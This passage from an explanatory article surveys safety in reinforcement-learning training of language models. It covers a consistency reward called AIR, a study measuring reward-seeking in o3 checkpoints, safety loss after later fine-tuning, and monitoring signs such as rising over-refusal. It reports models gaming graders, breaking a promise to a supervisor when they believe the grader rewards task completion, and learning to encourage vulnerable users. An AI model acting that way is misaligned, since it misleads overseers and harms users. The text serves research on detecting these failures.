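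A simple approach is to penalise differences in average reward between the versions. But if the anchors average 0.9 and the open prompts 0.4, training can remove the difference by bringing both to 0.65, which makes the model worse on the reliable prompts. AIR treats the anchors' average as a fixed target, so the penalty can change only the responses to open prompts. It adds this term to the usual GRPO update for each open response $y_i$ to a prompt $x_i$, with reward $r_i$:

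$$\lambda\,(\bar r_{\text{anchor}} - \bar r_{\text{open}})\, r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small constant. If the anchors average 0.9 and the open prompts average 0.4, the bracket is 0.5, and the term further increases the probability of well-rewarded open responses. If the open prompts average 0.95 and the anchors only 0.6, the bracket is −0.35, and the term makes those responses less likely because their scores are suspiciously high. This assumes that rewards are comparable across formats. If the multiple-choice version is simply harder, AIR will discourage good answers to the open version.

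Wang, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on a mix of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, with three responses per prompt. The table gives the safety results in percent. "Familiar" test prompts came from the same procedure as the training prompts, and "new" ones came from other models and procedures. GPT-4.1 judged the open responses.

| Training | Familiar, single prompts | Familiar, all versions correct | New, single prompts | New, all versions correct |
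|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 61.0 | 0.0 | 52.7 | 2.0 |
| GRPO | 96.9 | 71.2 | 73.0 | 13.7 |
| GRPO with a penalty on all differences | 82.2 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 8.8 |
| GRPO with AIR | 98.5 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 60.8 |

Ordinary GRPO looks nearly perfect on familiar single prompts, but when requests are worded in new ways, it handles every version correctly for only about one request in seven. AIR raises that to three in five. All the GRPO runs used the same groups of prompts, so the gain doesn't come from the extra prompt variety alone. The headline gains of 12.71% and 33.49% are in percentage points, averaged over all three subjects.

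They also tested a deliberately bad reward that gave full marks to any open response containing a refusal phrase such as "I am sorry". Policies trained with and without AIR both learned to collect that reward. An independent judge found that only the policy trained with AIR had also learned to respond safely, presumably because the anchors still had accurate rewards. The safety prompts all derive from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so the results don't show whether AIR increases over-refusal. A test of AIR's effect on safety would also need harmless requests, each in several versions.

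### Learning to please the grader

A model can also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. This *reward-seeking* is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tell the two apart by changing what the model believes about its grader.

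One test for reward-seeking uses two copies of a model, each fine-tuned on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing a piece of code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Reward-seeking is measured by how much the two copies' behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's preferences. Giving the grader and users opposite preferences rules out the harmless explanation that the model adopts the grader's preference because it assumes users share it. Stating the preference in the prompt would take less work but be less reliable, because a model may recognise the statement as a test.

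They applied this to successive checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that gave OpenAI's o3 its capabilities. In conflicts over coding style, later checkpoints more strongly favored the grader's preferences. Their responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives detailed results for honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who value honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

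| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the other checkpoint when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A test that the model recognised as grading honesty would therefore give a misleadingly good result. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. In a check on coding style, training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on programming tests raised the average difference in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

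The results from these o3 checkpoints show that long optimisation against graders can make a model's honesty depend on its beliefs about the grader. A safety reward might similarly teach a policy to be safe only when it expects someone to check, but nobody has tested this with the methods described here. The results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The checkpoints had also received no safety training, so the results don't show that rewarding safe responses causes reward-seeking, or that safety training fails to remove it.

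Reward-seeking has no established remedy. A wider range of training prompts may not help, since a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards scores well on those too. Højmark and colleagues recommend measuring reward-seeking during training, but this takes a lot of compute. Their coding-style tests alone needed 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Looking for written reasoning about graders takes much less, but a model can act on its beliefs about graders without writing them down.

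### Losing safety in later training

Developers often continue training a model after its safety training, for example to improve its mathematics. The same weights produce answers to all prompts, so later training can change responses to harmful requests even if the new data contains no harmful requests. The only reliable sign is a worse result when the developer repeats the safety tests.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code preserves safety. On average over their models and five sets of harmful prompts, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. Results for the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, are more mixed:

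| Starting model | Later training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | supervised, OpenThinker | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | supervised, s1.1 | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO on mathematics | 62.6% | 52.6% |
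| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++ on mathematics | 62.6% | 38.0% |

The large improvements are in a mathematics model that wasn't instruction-tuned and wasn't very safe to begin with. All three instruction-tuned models trained by reinforcement learning became slightly more harmful on this set. The increase for the 32B model is too large to be chance, although its results on the four smaller sets hardly changed. Reinforcement learning still did far less damage than supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3's rate of unsafe answers doubled between supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, which is another reason not to assume that reinforcement learning will preserve safety.

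The comparison between GRPO and REINFORCE++ is weak evidence about which rule preserves safety. It starts from the mathematics model, and Cho and colleagues trained only the REINFORCE++ version and took the GRPO version from another project.

They also explain this theoretically. For the best policy under a KL penalty, safety changes only if safe responses are systematically more or less likely to earn the reward. A mathematics reward gives zero to every response to a harmful request, so it shouldn't change how the model responds to those requests. But this argument treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them.

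The danger is greater when unsafe responses can earn the new reward. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens used GRPO to train 11 instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on simulated user satisfaction. Half the users were vulnerable and wanted validation for things like starting to smoke. A response could score well by encouraging the harm, but also by being warm or asking questions.

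Two base models of 7 billion parameters, trained as therapy chatbots, learned to encourage vulnerable users, while instruction-tuned models of the same size showed little or no such behaviour. Earlier safety training therefore offered some protection, probably because GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples. This comparison covers only the therapy setting, so it doesn't show whether the protection holds elsewhere. The effect of model size varied between settings. Larger instruction-tuned models became less harmful than small ones as therapy chatbots (rank correlation between size and harm of −0.84), but more harmful as general advisers (0.81) and in political discussions (0.72).

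Changing the adviser's prompt to a therapist's broke the link between model size and harm. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that larger models respond better to explicit cues for caution, but also infer more accurately from a user's tone what that user wants to hear.

Tests before the later training mostly didn't reveal the risk. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model started with no measurable tendency to exploit vulnerable users and ended up worse than the two smaller models. Scores for jailbreak resistance barely correlated with the harm that emerged. A score for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, predicted the harm well only in the general-advice setting.

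Cho and colleagues rewarded correct answers, while Eshuijs and colleagues used a reward that the model could increase by giving harmful encouragement. This difference probably explains much of the gap between their findings. Further training with a reward that favours harmful responses can remove safety behaviour, so developers should repeat the full set of safety tests after every later training stage, including stages that seem unrelated to safety.

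### Signs to watch during a run

Some problems show up in simple measurements before a full evaluation. Measuring the refusal rate requires difficult harmless prompts as well as easy ones. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs with the probability reward, Qwen's refusal rate rose only from 8.4% to 10.0% on XSTest's safe prompts, but from 17.9% to 47.8% on OR-Bench's hard prompts.

The normal spread of rewards depends on the grader. On Llama, every response received the same reward in 92% of groups for harmful prompts under the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. A developer should therefore compare each measurement with its value early in the same run rather than with a universal threshold. Checking several checkpoints also helps, because checkpoints from a single run often differed more than final models trained with different rewards.

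| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Response length falls sharply | stock refusals or empty answers, as in TARS with harmful prompts only | read samples; add harmless prompts with a helpfulness reward |
| Refusals of harmless prompts rise | the policy reacts to alarming words, or the reward favours refusal | add borderline harmless prompts; check how the grader scores refusals |
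| Rewards within most groups are nearly equal | every response is safe, or every response is unsafe | check the average reward; if it is low, add demonstrations or use a graded score |
| KL keeps rising while independent ratings stall or fall | the policy is exploiting the reward | return to an earlier checkpoint and correct the reward before continuing |
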